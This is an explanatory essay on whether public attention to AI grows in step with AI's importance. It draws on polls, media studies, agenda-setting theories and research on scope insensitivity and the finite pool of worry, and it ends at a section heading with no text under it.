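# Does public attention to AI keep pace with its importance? The evidence on saturation

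## What it means for attention to keep pace with importance

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that normally requires human intelligence, such as answering questions, writing programs or recognising faces. Since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, AI has been a subject of public debate, with news coverage, opinion polls and political disputes. Public attention to AI is the time or thought that people give to it. Researchers measure it by what people search for, read, watch, share or mention.

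A common claim is that AI systems are growing more capable and the stakes are rising, but people are not reading, watching or talking about AI proportionally more. The weaker version of this claim is that attention is growing, but more slowly than importance. The stronger version is that attention is saturated, so more articles or higher stakes attract little or no more of it. Either version could be true of newspaper readers but not of voters, so a test must first specify whose attention it measures and what counts as attention.

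### Awareness, concern, salience and engagement

Awareness, the least demanding measure, records whether a person has heard of AI, and how much. In February 2026, 96% of US adults had heard or read at least a little about AI, and 48% had heard a lot, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The share who had heard a lot nearly doubled from 26% in 2022, but it was already 47% in 2025. Pew also dropped a short preamble from the question in 2026, which makes the change since 2025 harder to interpret. Awareness cannot pass 100%, so once everyone has heard of AI, the figure would stay the same even if people thought about it ten times as much.

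Concern is how worried people say they are when surveyed about a subject. Saad (2026) reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, published by the polling company Gallup, that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven percentage points more than a year before. Because the interviewer raises the subject, workers who say they are worried may not have thought about it that week.

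Salience is how high a subject ranks when people must choose between subjects or name what matters most. It is relative because everyone has limited time, resources and "mental bandwidth", as the political science site Good Authority puts it. When Gallup (2026) asked Americans in July to name the country's most important problem in their own words, fewer than 0.5% gave an answer about the advance of computers or technology, the category nearest to AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, reports that much research finds broad support for strong regulation of AI, but that AI places low when respondents rank it against other issues.

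Engagement is recorded audience behaviour, such as clicks, reading time, views, shares and comments. For AI, it might be how many visitors open a newspaper's story about a new chatbot and how long they spend on it. These records don't rely on what people tell interviewers. However, *Social Physics* (2026), an overview of research on collective behaviour, stresses that recommendation algorithms now affect what people see, in what order and for how long. A drop in views of AI videos may therefore come from a change at the platform rather than from viewers' boredom. Using AI also differs from engaging with it as a subject, since someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every evening may never read about the technology.

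The measures can diverge. Between 2025 and 2026, the fear of losing work to technology rose by seven points, while the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose by one. Sound polls could therefore support both the claim that attention has stalled and the claim that the public is increasingly anxious. GovAI, a research organisation on AI governance, notes in its overview *What does the public think about AI* that survey results on AI depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing.

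### The elasticity of attention

Economists use the word elasticity for how strongly one quantity responds to another, as sales respond to price. The elasticity of attention can be defined in the same way:

elasticity of attention = percentage change in attention ÷ percentage change in importance

Suppose the importance of AI rises by 10%. If attention also rises by 10%, the elasticity is 1 and attention has kept pace. If attention rises by 4%, the elasticity is 0.4, so attention has grown, but by less than importance. An elasticity near zero means saturation. If attention rises by 15%, the elasticity is 1.5 and attention has grown faster than importance, as it might in a craze. The elasticity can also be negative, if people pay less attention to a subject as it becomes more important.

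Simple percentages give awkward results for large changes, so elasticity is better measured as the logarithm of attention's growth factor divided by the logarithm of importance's growth factor. If this elasticity, *E*, is constant, attention is proportional to importance raised to the power *E*. At *E* = 0.5, a hundredfold rise in importance brings a tenfold rise in attention. People living through such a period would see AI everywhere and find talk of public neglect absurd, even though attention per unit of importance had fallen by 90%.

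Elasticity measures only changes, so a subject can have the "right" elasticity while always getting far too much or too little attention. Causes of death show how large this mismatch can be. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage by the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of the deaths but 7% of the coverage. In the New York Times, terrorism's share of coverage was over 18,000 times its share of deaths. The article also cites earlier research in which changes in death rates accounted for only a tiny fraction of changes in coverage, which suggests that coverage responds weakly to changes in deaths as well as being out of proportion to them.

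Natural disasters allow a more direct estimate because each has a date and a death toll. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, used 3,769 disasters and about 135 million articles from 466 news sources to measure how much more one country's media wrote about another after a disaster there. Coverage rose with deaths, but not smoothly. It climbed substantially once a disaster had killed more than about 20 people, so no single elasticity describes the response. An earthquake raised foreign coverage of the affected country by 7.4% within three days, while floods, droughts and extreme temperatures produced no robust increase.

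Much of the variation had little to do with severity. The type of disaster, its length and its death toll together explained about 12% of the differences in coverage, and adding the ties between the two countries brought this to about 19%. By the model's estimate, German media respond to a storm that kills 43 people in Italy about as strongly as to one that kills 100 in Bangladesh. The study has since been published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, according to the University of Bonn's *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026). It covers what journalists publish, and Fetzer and Garg warn that public attention does not necessarily follow.

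Other news can also change how much attention a subject gets while its importance stays the same. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg examined about 5,000 disasters between 1968 and 2002 and found that American relief depended on whether a disaster coincided with events such as the Olympic Games. They argue that the Games crowded disasters out of the news. Similarly, an elasticity for AI calculated over a single year could be low because of a war or an election, and would then reveal little about AI.

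### Three kinds of saturation

People who say that the public is "saturated" with AI may mean any of three things.

One is a ceiling on the share of all attention that a single subject can take. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, argued that the limit comes more from the audience than from the media. In studies that let respondents name as many important issues as they liked, they named four or five at most on average. Adding outlets does not change this, and *Junk News Bubbles* (2020), a modelling study of online attention, makes the same point about the internet, where audiences' time stays limited however much space there is to fill. Once a subject reached its ceiling, its share of people's reading and talk would stay flat while its coverage and stakes kept rising. Ceilings need not be rigid, however. In Zhu's test, on 48 weeks of American news and polls in 1990–91,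 the budget deficit and the Gulf conflict took concern from each other, but news about either increased concern about the recession.

Another is a fall in attention per item, meaning total attention divided by the number of articles, videos or posts. This happens whenever supply grows faster than attention, even if total attention has no ceiling. On Digg, a website where users voted for news stories, the popularity a story could expect depended strongly on how many others appeared at about the same time, according to *An individual-based model of collective attention* (2009). An equally good story could therefore be less popular because more stories appeared alongside it.

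Then there is familiarity, which turns news into background. Wu and Huberman (2007), in *Novelty and Collective Attention*, followed 1,110 Digg stories minute by minute and fitted a simple model:

N(t) = (1 + r(t) X(t)) × N(t − 1)

N is the number of votes a story has collected, X is a random positive growth rate, and r is a novelty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero. If r stayed at 1, votes would keep attracting more votes indefinitely. In the data, a story's novelty fell by half within 69 minutes, and r was below 0.03 after three hours. Part of that decline must come from the site's layout, since stories usually left the front page after an hour or two.

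The 69-minute figure shouldn't be applied to AI, which is a subject made of thousands of stories. The model in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) is more relevant because it deals with topics. In the model, a topic grows as people imitate one another, then slows as recent content about it piles up and becomes boring, and other topics take over. The topic can return because old content drops out of memory. This pattern fits Twitter data from 2013 to 2016. The number of tweets carrying the leading hashtags doubled, yet the average hashtag's peak stayed about as high as before, and its time in the top 50 fell from 17.5 hours to 11.9. If attention to AI follows the same pattern, a quiet spell after heavy coverage is weak evidence of lasting saturation, and a better test is whether the next large event brings people back.

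### A worked example

Imagine a news site that publishes 100 articles a week. At first 2 of them are about AI, and one regular reader reads both. Some years later 20 of the 100 are about AI, and she reads 6.

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI articles published per week | 2 | 20 | 10 times as many |
| AI articles she reads per week | 2 | 6 | 3 times as many |
| Readings per AI article | 1.0 | 0.3 | down 70% |

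Her total attention to AI has tripled, but her attention per item has fallen by 70%. It is therefore true both that interest in AI is growing and that AI articles do worse than they used to.

Now suppose that she reads 40 articles a week both before and after, so that the average article on the site has a 40% chance of being read by her. For AI articles, that chance has fallen from 100%, well above the average, to 30%, below it. An editor who saw this would have good reason to commission fewer of them. Yet AI's share of her reading has risen from 5% to 15%. She has not reached a ceiling either, since the 18 additional articles brought 4 additional readings, or about 0.2 each, which is low but not zero.

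The example doesn't show whether her attention has kept pace with AI's importance. Her elasticity is 1 if AI has become three times as important, but about 0.5 if it has become ten times as important. The number of articles is not a reliable measure of importance, because editors may publish more about AI when it is merely fashionable.

### Why importance is hard to measure

Using the public's own rating of AI's importance would make the test circular, since it would compare one kind of public response with another. The standard survey question about the "most important problem" also doesn't isolate importance. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, pointed out that it mixes how much people care about an issue with how far they are from getting what they want on it. In his model, a person multiplies the two and names the issue with the highest product. Suppose a voter gives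 AI 5 for importance and 4 for how bad things are, which makes 20, and gives prices 5 and 6, which makes 30. She names prices. If inflation then eases and the 6 becomes a 3, prices fall to 15 and she names AI, although nothing about AI has changed. Replacing "problem" with "issue" in the question hardly helps. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found the answers strikingly similar and concluded that an effective measure of issue importance "remains elusive".

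So importance has to be measured some other way, and the candidates measure different things. What AI systems can do is the most direct sign of technical progress, but capabilities have no natural unit. A system that scores 80% on an exam is not twice as important as one that scores 40%, and once systems have mastered an exam, it cannot measure further progress. Money invested has a unit, but it reflects what investors expect, and in a bubble it would rise without any change in what AI means for society. Expert estimates of risk come closest to what people have in mind when they worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. But experts disagree with one another, and an expert who changes their estimate from 5% to 10% doubles the measure by changing their mind.

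The effects AI has already had are easier to count. Pew Research Center found that in February 2026, 36% of US adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, and 87% had heard of AI chatbots, up from 72% in August 2024. Saad reported that by September, more than a quarter of workers feared for their jobs. These figures give some idea of how fast AI has entered ordinary life, but only the first is about effects. The others are about awareness and concern. Counting present effects also leaves out any future harm or benefit, which for many people is the main reason to pay attention.

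Whether attention has kept pace can depend on how importance is measured. The share of Americans who have heard a lot about AI, a rough proxy for attention, rose from 26% to 48% between 2022 and 2026. The elasticity of attention is almost 0.9, close to proportional, if the measure of importance doubled in those years, but below 0.3 if it grew tenfold.

People who disagree about how important AI is will also disagree about whether it gets too little attention, even when they accept the same audience figures. Coverage that seems excessive to a reader who thinks the technology is oversold will seem thin to one who fears a catastrophe. One Man and His Blog's *Getting AI in perspective* (2025), a commentary on digital journalism, complains of "AI over-saturation" in the trade. It attributes this to managers who watched their predecessors respond too slowly to the internet and are now over-correcting,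 by being too credulous about AI and giving it too much attention. *Which audience is most neglected in AI safety communications*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead rates the general public as the most neglected audience for warnings about AI.

Even if people agreed on the stakes, that would not settle how much attention is enough. Our World in Data had an undisputed measure in the death statistics, but still did not want coverage to match it exactly, because a newspaper that constantly covered heart disease and kidney failure would be dull and soon go out of business.

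## Theories of why issues compete for limited attention

Coverage does not follow importance, partly because newspapers need to keep their readers. Researchers on agenda-setting, the process by which some subjects come to occupy the public, the press and governments, have proposed other reasons. According to *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Sweden in the ChatGPT era, the field owes much to Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw's finding that news media influence which subjects people think about. The field's main theories are decades older than ChatGPT, so any prediction about AI drawn from them is an inference. Some imply that attention will level off or fall regardless of how AI's importance changes, while others allow for it to rise.

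### The issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of fading interest comes from an economist, Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*. He described a cycle of five stages, which vary in length but nearly always come in the same order:

1. Pre-problem: a bad social condition exists and may alarm experts, but most people pay it little attention.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: the public notices the problem, often because of a dramatic event, and feels confident that society can solve it. Simonpoli (2023) gives the murder of George Floyd as an example.
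3. Realising the cost: people learn that a solution would be expensive and would demand sacrifices, partly because many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. Gradual decline: some people become discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid the subject, and others get bored.
5. Post-problem: another issue takes over, and the old one gets only occasional bursts of interest.

In Downs's account, people lose interest in a problem after they understand what a solution would cost, though the problem may be as large as ever. He still expected such a problem to get more attention on average than one the public had never discovered, because the organisations and programmes founded during the period of enthusiasm often survive it.

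Attention may also fade because people trust others to handle the problem. *Changing Homeland Security*, written after the bombings in Madrid and London, describes the public's declining vigilance as a sign of trust in the professionals who deal with the threat. If people stopped following AI, audience data alone would not show whether they trusted regulators or had given up.

The evidence for the cycle is mixed. Peters and Hogwood (1985) objected that it rested on perceptions rather than data, and tested it on American government organisations. They found that organisational activity in a policy area usually peaked during the period of greatest public concern or just after it, which fits Downs's claim that public enthusiasm creates institutions that outlast it. But *Risk Communication in Asian Countries* (2020), a study of Twitter discussion of Covid-19, notes that not all issues go through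 the five stages. Plant biotechnology is also hard to fit to the cycle. Nisbet and Huge (2006) examined 25 years of its coverage in the New York Times and the Washington Post to ask why it had caused so little controversy in the United States compared with the rest of the world. The technology was much the same everywhere, so its properties alone can't explain the difference.

### Does AI meet the conditions for the cycle?

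Downs expected the cycle only for problems that meet three conditions. First, a minority suffers much more from the problem than most people do. Second, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem is not, or is no longer, exciting in itself.

For now, AI seems to meet the condition that only a minority suffers from the problem, because its harms fall unevenly. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from the two months after its launch. People in jobs that depend on writing joined the discussion later and were more sceptical than people in jobs that depend on programming or mathematics. The study attributes this to economic self-interest, since ChatGPT could help programmers but might replace writers. Many other workers fear losing their jobs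 but have not lost them. If AI left a large part of the workforce unemployed, the condition would no longer hold.

Existential risk fits the condition poorly because it threatens everyone and nobody has yet suffered from it. Downs faced a milder version of this problem with the environment. He thought interest in it would fade more slowly than usual, partly because pollution threatened almost everyone.

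AI clearly meets the condition about benefits. Many people use it every day, and the companies that build it and their investors are a powerful minority. A voter who wants AI development to slow down will eventually hear that her tools would improve more slowly and that her pension fund owns shares in the companies. This is the stage when people discover what a solution would require them to give up, before their interest declines.

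Whether AI stays exciting is harder to judge. New products often are exciting, especially when anyone can try them, but excitement about a product is different from interest in a problem. Downs pointed out that much of the public consumes news as entertainment, and a danger with no pictures or victims competes badly with other entertainment. Repetition also makes the argument that a future AI system might escape human control less interesting, without changing whether it is sound.

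The cycle therefore suits AI's dangers better than AI as a whole. It predicts that attention to the dangers will peak and then decline as debate turns to what people would have to give up to address them, while interest in new products may continue. Hungarian Conservative's *AI Fatigue* suggests the decline has already begun. It cites a 2025 survey of people aged 15 to 39, in which only 37% of Americans and 21% of Hungarians wanted more public discussion of AI. But large majorities in the same survey said people talked about AI much more than five years before. People who don't want more discussion when there is already a lot of it have not necessarily turned away from the subject.

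Because the stages have no fixed length and the theory allows for revivals, a single quiet or busy year can't show whether it is right. Better evidence against it would be a run of years in which each peak in attention to AI's dangers was higher than the last, and so was the level attention fell back to, while all three conditions still held.

### Arenas with limited space

The five stages describe how attention changes but explain less about why one issue displaces another. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, argued that competition between issues moves each one from stage to stage, so cycle models and competition models complement each other.

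In the classic competition model, by the sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), social problems compete for attention in "public arenas" such as newspapers, television, legislatures and courts. Each arena has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems it can deal with at once. According to Zhu, an American network news bulletin around 1990 ran for about 22 minutes excluding commercials and fitted in 12 to 15 stories, while the front page of the New York Times usually had seven or eight. Individuals are also limited by their time, their money and what Hilgartner and Bosk call "surplus compassion", the concern left over once people have dealt with their own troubles.

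Editors, politicians and campaigners choose which problems fill the space. They favour dramatic and novel problems, and those that suit the political mood or their own working routines. Attention in one arena also increases attention in others. A parliamentary hearing produces news stories, for example, which lead to demands for another hearing. Attention to a problem can grow quickly this way until it reaches the carrying capacity or the audience tires of hearing the same thing.

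*Junk News Bubbles* turns part of this account into equations. Let π be a subject's share of all attention. Its next share, before correction, is

p(t + 1) = π(t) + α × (π(t) − π(t − 1)) + noise

where α measures how strongly platforms and users reward whatever is already rising. Shares that come out negative are set to zero, and then all shares are scaled so that they add up to 1. Suppose α is 1.5 and AI's share rises from 10% to 12%. Leaving out the noise, that gain of two percentage points leads to a gain of 3 points in the next period and 4.5 in the one after, which takes AI to 19.5%. Other subjects lose what AI gains. Once some of them have fallen to zero they have nothing more to lose, so the scaling cuts into AI's growth. AI then slows down, and subjects that are rising faster draw attention away from it.

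This calculation does not include AI's importance, so the model can produce a boom and a slump in attention with no change in the stakes. It can't show that attention to AI behaves this way, because it was not fitted to data and by design excludes outside shocks such as wars and earthquakes.

The public arenas model predicts that AI's share of attention will rise fast and then level off, and that AI stories will increasingly compete with one another for the same space. It also predicts what Hilgartner and Bosk call "successive waves of problem definitions". Campaigners who can no longer get space for AI as a threat to jobs may get it for AI as a threat to children, and later to human survival. Total attention could then stay level while each subject rose and fell, so a researcher tracking only one subject would mistake a change of subject for a loss of interest in AI.

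AI may also exceed its ceiling, because it can enter the news as part of other subjects. Stories about cheating on exams with AI or about AI drones take up space meant for education and war. It would count against the model if AI's share kept growing for years without new drama or new angles, or if the least dramatic AI stories did as well as the most dramatic ones.

### Zero-sum agendas

Zhu made the competition stricter: a person who becomes concerned about one issue stops being concerned about another. Psychologists have a similar idea about emotion, the "finite pool of worry". In Zhu's model, public concern about an issue changes through two opposing flows. Applied to AI, it becomes

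change in concern about AI = b × (AI news × concern about other issues) − c × (other news × concern about AI)

News about AI leads some people to shift their concern from another issue to AI, and other news leads some to shift their concern away from AI. The constants b and c measure how effective each kind of news is at causing these shifts.

The model can be simplified by treating all other issues as a single rival to AI. Let M be AI's share of the news and P the share of people who name AI as their main concern. The flows balance when b × M × (1 − P) = c × (1 − M) × P. If b and c are equal, P ends up equal to M, so if 5% of the news is about AI, 5% of people will name it. Doubling the number of AI stories doesn't change P if other stories double as well. If AI news is only half as effective as other news (b = c/2), P settles at about 2.6% instead. Gallup's figure for answers about advancing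 technology is lower still, at under 0.5%. On this model, either AI has a tiny share of the news that forms people's priorities, or AI news is ineffective at making AI people's main concern.

Unlike the other issues in Zhu's test, the recession gained public concern from news about its rivals. Zhu's explanation is that reporters often speculated about how the budget deficit or the Gulf conflict would affect the economy.

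If stories about schools, elections and war keep mentioning AI, they may add to concern about it, as war news did for the recession. But AI coverage may instead raise concern about other issues. A story about layoffs caused by AI may make readers worry about the economy, and they would then answer an open-ended survey question by naming jobs. Surveys would therefore record concern produced by heavy AI coverage under another heading.

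The test covered only three issues, which made up about 40% of survey answers at the time. It used totals for the whole public, so it can't show that individuals swapped one concern for another. In a later study, Peng and Zhu examined the American public agenda over 60 years and found that competition between issues prevailed over cooperation and peaceful coexistence, according to CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), a notice from Zhu's research centre in Hong Kong.

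In Zhu's preliminary test, models that looked at one issue alone overstated the effect of its news coverage by 30% to 78%. A chart that compares only AI coverage and concern about AI could mislead in the same way. Zhu's model also assumes that the news leads and the public follows, whereas *Setting the AI Agenda* cites research on presidential elections in which influence over the agenda partly moved from the news media to automated accounts and the public.

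If attention is zero-sum, AI should lose some of it during wars, elections and price rises, and regain it when they pass. The clearest evidence against this would be a long rise in the share of people who name AI first, while rival issues were also getting more coverage.

### Institutions that ignore a problem and then overreact

The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue that a legislature can debate only a few subjects at a time, so it leaves the rest to specialists in committees, agencies and interest groups. These specialists work with a simplified picture of the problem and disregard information that doesn't fit. Small warnings have little effect, and the gap between policy and reality widens. When the problem finally gets politicians' attention, they try to make up for years of neglect all at once, often by doing too much. Government budgets follow this pattern.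 Most yearly changes are tiny, a few are enormous, and moderate changes are rarer than they would be if governments adjusted smoothly.

Suppose that AI's importance rises by 10 points a year, and that a legislature reacts only when the gap between importance and its attention reaches 50 points. It does nothing for four years, then raises its attention by 50 points in the fifth, or by 70 if its members are frightened. A researcher who studied only the first four years would calculate an elasticity of zero and conclude that the legislature was indifferent to AI, while one who studied only the fifth would conclude that it had panicked, even though it followed the same rule throughout.

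A long flat period in AI hearings and laws is therefore weak evidence about the future. A jump in attention may depend as much on a change in how politicians understand AI as on the stakes. For example, if the responsible committees see AI as a matter of industrial competition, they may treat reports of accidents as irrelevant until an accident is too large to ignore. The theory would look wrong if legislative attention to AI grew moderately each year, in line with the technology.

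The theory is about institutions, and the public may not behave the same way. Hogwood and Peters found that government activity peaks with public concern or soon after it, which suggests that voters can push governments to act.

### Issues that people meet in their own lives

According to the theories so far, attention depends heavily on what the media and politicians choose to present. Zucker (1978) argued in *The Variable Nature of News Media Influence* that this dependence varies by issue. News influences opinion most when an issue is unobtrusive (people have little direct experience of it) and has not been prominent for long. Zucker found that television news influenced American opinion on pollution, drug abuse and energy, but found no such effect for unemployment or the cost of living, which people experience directly when they buy food.

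Obtrusive issues, which people experience directly, can gain public attention without competing for news space. Attention to them can then rise with their effects. Rauchfleisch and colleagues note that debates about AI were mostly abstract and far from daily life before ChatGPT, which let people form opinions from their own use.

But most people encounter AI, unlike inflation, as something useful. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails experiences the technology directly without experiencing its harms. Even people it harms may not recognise the cause. A translator who gets fewer commissions may not know whether to blame AI or a weak economy. Existential risk from AI is among the least obtrusive issues.

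Zucker's theory therefore makes different predictions for different AI issues. Attention to AI's effect on jobs should grow as more people lose work and can see that AI is the reason, even if newspapers lose interest. Attention to existential risk should depend on news coverage, and each further month of coverage should change fewer minds the longer the subject has been prominent. The theory would fail its test if workers who lost their jobs to AI thought about it no more than similar workers who didn't. Comparing heavy users of AI with everyone else would be a weaker test, because people who already find AI interesting are more likely to use it.

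### Events that renew attention

An issue can also overtake its competitors after what Thomas Birkland calls a focusing event. This is a sudden, relatively rare event that causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Earthquakes and oil spills are typical examples. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) explains that such events lead interest groups to mobilise and try to expand or contain the issue. The outcome depends on the type of event and how the groups are organised. Safety campaigners would presumably present a serious AI accident as a warning about the whole technology, while the company responsible would present it as a fault it had since repaired.

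Rauchfleisch and colleagues apply the idea to the launch of ChatGPT, although it was a planned event rather than a disaster. The launch drew 1.6 million Twitter users in 117 countries into the discussion. OpenAI's earlier image generator, DALL·E, had prompted much less discussion. They attribute the difference to the greater role of text in people's work, the difficulty of telling AI-written text from human writing, and OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. The discussion became more critical over the following weeks, mainly because more sceptical people joined it, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds. An event can therefore bring in new people as well as win back those who have lost interest.

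Downs's cycle assumes a problem, such as poverty, whose basic facts change slowly while the public's mood changes fast. AI itself changes quickly, and its developers have commercial reasons to keep producing events. Suppose that each event brings 10 units of attention in its first month and half as much in each month after that, for a total of about 20. With one such event a month, attention settles at 20 units, even though interest in each event fades within months. With two a month, it settles at 40. For attention to keep rising, events must become more frequent or larger.

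Focusing events must also keep their effect when they recur. If each event draws 10% less attention than the one before, the eighth will draw less than half as much as the first. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* reports something like this for hurricanes. It compared Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the Covid-19 pandemic, and found significantly less public interest in the later two groups. It attributes the fall to the information overload, misinformation and political polarisation that came with the pandemic. With only six storms per period, differences between the storms could account for some of the fall. Still, Birkland's definition requires focusing events to be relatively rare, and monthly AI launches are not. People may soon treat product launches as routine, while a new kind of accident could still have its full effect.

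### Predictions for AI

| Theory | Expected shape of attention to AI | Observation that would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issue-attention cycle | One large rise, then a long decline with brief revivals, above all for AI's dangers | Peaks and low points both keep rising for years while the three conditions hold |
| Public arenas | A fast rise to a ceiling, with different AI problems taking turns below it | AI's share keeps growing without new drama or new angles |
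| Zero-sum agendas | Ups and downs that mirror those of rival issues | Concern about AI keeps rising while rival issues also get more coverage |
| Institutions that ignore and overreact | Long flat periods in legislatures, then sudden jumps | Moderate, steady growth in line with the technology |
| Obtrusive issues | A rise that follows AI's visible effects on people's lives, with or without news coverage | People whom AI has harmed pay it no more attention than similar people whom it has not |
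| Focusing events | Jumps after major events, with a rising average if events grow larger or more frequent | Major new events bring no jump in attention |

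## Psychological studies of worry, repetition and scale

Theories about crowded agendas describe the public as a whole, but attention to AI also depends on how individuals respond when a danger grows, when a second danger appears, or when they hear the same warning again. Economists and psychologists have studied these responses, mostly by asking people about wildlife, pollution and climate change, and more recently about AI.

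### Insensitivity to scope

People are insensitive to scope when they value a benefit about the same however large it is. The standard example comes from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, by Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992). Contingent valuation puts a price on things that nobody sells, such as the survival of wild birds, by asking people what they would pay for them. The researchers recruited 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta and asked what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migratory waterfowl were dying. Each of the three versions of the questionnaire gave a different number of birds that the covers would save each year.

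| Birds saved per year | Share of the bird population, as described | Mean payment | Median payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | $88 | $25 |

A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the mean payment by 10%, or about 0.05 standard deviations, which is an elasticity of about 0.02. Each group had about 285 people after data cleaning, and no two groups' mean payments differed significantly.

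Exxon paid for this research after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, when it expected a damages claim based on contingent valuation. Exxon stood to benefit from evidence against the method, but Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, later wrote that the company had not influenced the work.

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, defended the method. He pointed out that the questionnaires also gave the percentages in the table, so a respondent who went by those would have seen three small programmes of similar size. He also objected that shoppers filling in a form at a mall don't think hard about it, and that a few huge answers distorted the averages. With the extreme answers removed, payments rose by about $8.50 for each additional percentage point of birds saved. Carson conceded that the study should probably count as evidence of insensitivity,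 but listed over 30 others in which people offered significantly more money for a larger benefit.

Those studies tested whether people value a larger benefit more, not whether the value rises in proportion. Schkade and Payne repeated the bird experiment with 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. When Carson removed the two largest answers, mean payments rose from about $54 for 2,000 birds to $62 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. These people were sensitive to scope, but the elasticity was only about 0.11. So even on Carson's reading of the evidence, people's responses can grow far more slowly than the stakes.

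The design of the test also affects the result. *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999) found that people offered more money for a larger set of endangered species than for part of it when separate groups valued each, but not when the same people valued both.

A weak response to scale may be rational. A commenter on *Scope Insensitivity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observed that someone who would pay $100 to save 10 swans doesn't have the $1 million needed to save 100,000 at the same rate. People may also doubt that a very large programme will work. Carson cites a survey in which respondents valued preserving all of Kentucky's horse farms less than preserving 75% of them, probably because they found the complete plan implausible.

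Attention is more limited than money. Someone who spends ten minutes a day reading about AI would need almost 17 hours a day to match a hundredfold increase in its importance. The extra reading would also be less useful, since the twentieth article on a danger mostly repeats what the first good one explained. A tenfold larger risk could justify a tenfold larger government budget without justifying ten times as much reading by each citizen, especially one who can do little about the risk.

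The psychologist Paul Slovic describes a stronger effect, psychic numbing, in which feelings about deaths do not grow in step with the number of victims and may even weaken as it rises. One identified child can therefore move people more than statistics about thousands. If feelings drive attention, raising the possible death toll of an AI disaster from millions to billions would attract little more attention. But psychic numbing concerns the number of victims, and AI can also become more important because a disaster becomes more likely or closer in time. The bird study did not vary likelihood or timing.

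### The finite pool of worry

Attention may also have an emotional limit. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new threat reduces their worry about older ones. The idea comes from work by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, and the psychologist Elke Weber applied it to the environment. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, Weber attributed dips in public concern about climate change to the terrorist attacks of 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008.

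Some of the early evidence doesn't distinguish how much people worry about an issue from how they rank it against others. Grist (2010) reported that when unemployment rose in a California county, fewer residents chose the environment as the most important policy issue. The environment can fall in such a ranking even if people worry about it as much as before. A better test is to ask people about each worry separately.

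Covid-19 provided a test of whether new worries displace old ones, because it gave almost everybody a new and serious worry within weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of four measures of how serious they thought climate change was did not change significantly. The fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale, or 0.09 standard deviations, which is too small to notice in any individual. During a strict lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% chose Covid-19.

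Meanwhile, the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell 56%, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020, in a set of about 124 million tweets. Evensen and colleagues acknowledge that school strikes, Australian wildfires and other climate news between the two surveys might have offset some loss of worry. Only 67% of the original sample returned for the second survey, which is another reason for caution.

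In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) distinguished worry from attention, combining people's own reports of both with data from Twitter and the news in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to Covid-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. An early version of the study, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When a person's worry about Covid-19 increased, their worry about climate change tended to increase too. Attention to terrorism fell along with attention to climate change, while attention to the economy and unemployment rose. The pandemic had caused much of the economic trouble, so people could follow both subjects at once.

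The evidence is mixed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health and sleep, cites work in which climate worry decreased during armed conflicts. Even when worry does fall, the cause may not be an emotional limit. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes a rival explanation, in which people under acute threat compare their risks and deliberately give the slower ones lower priority.

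If attention itself makes dangers frightening, a finite pool of attention should eventually affect worry. CU Boulder (2020) reported experiments in which directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even momentarily, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. Yet climate worry persisted through many months of reduced attention. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, because opinions grow more stable as a subject becomes familiar.

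People have had much less time to develop a settled worry about AI, so that worry may be weaker than worry about climate change was in 2020. If it follows the same pattern, a war or a recession would sharply reduce how much people read and post about AI, but polls would show them as worried as before.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

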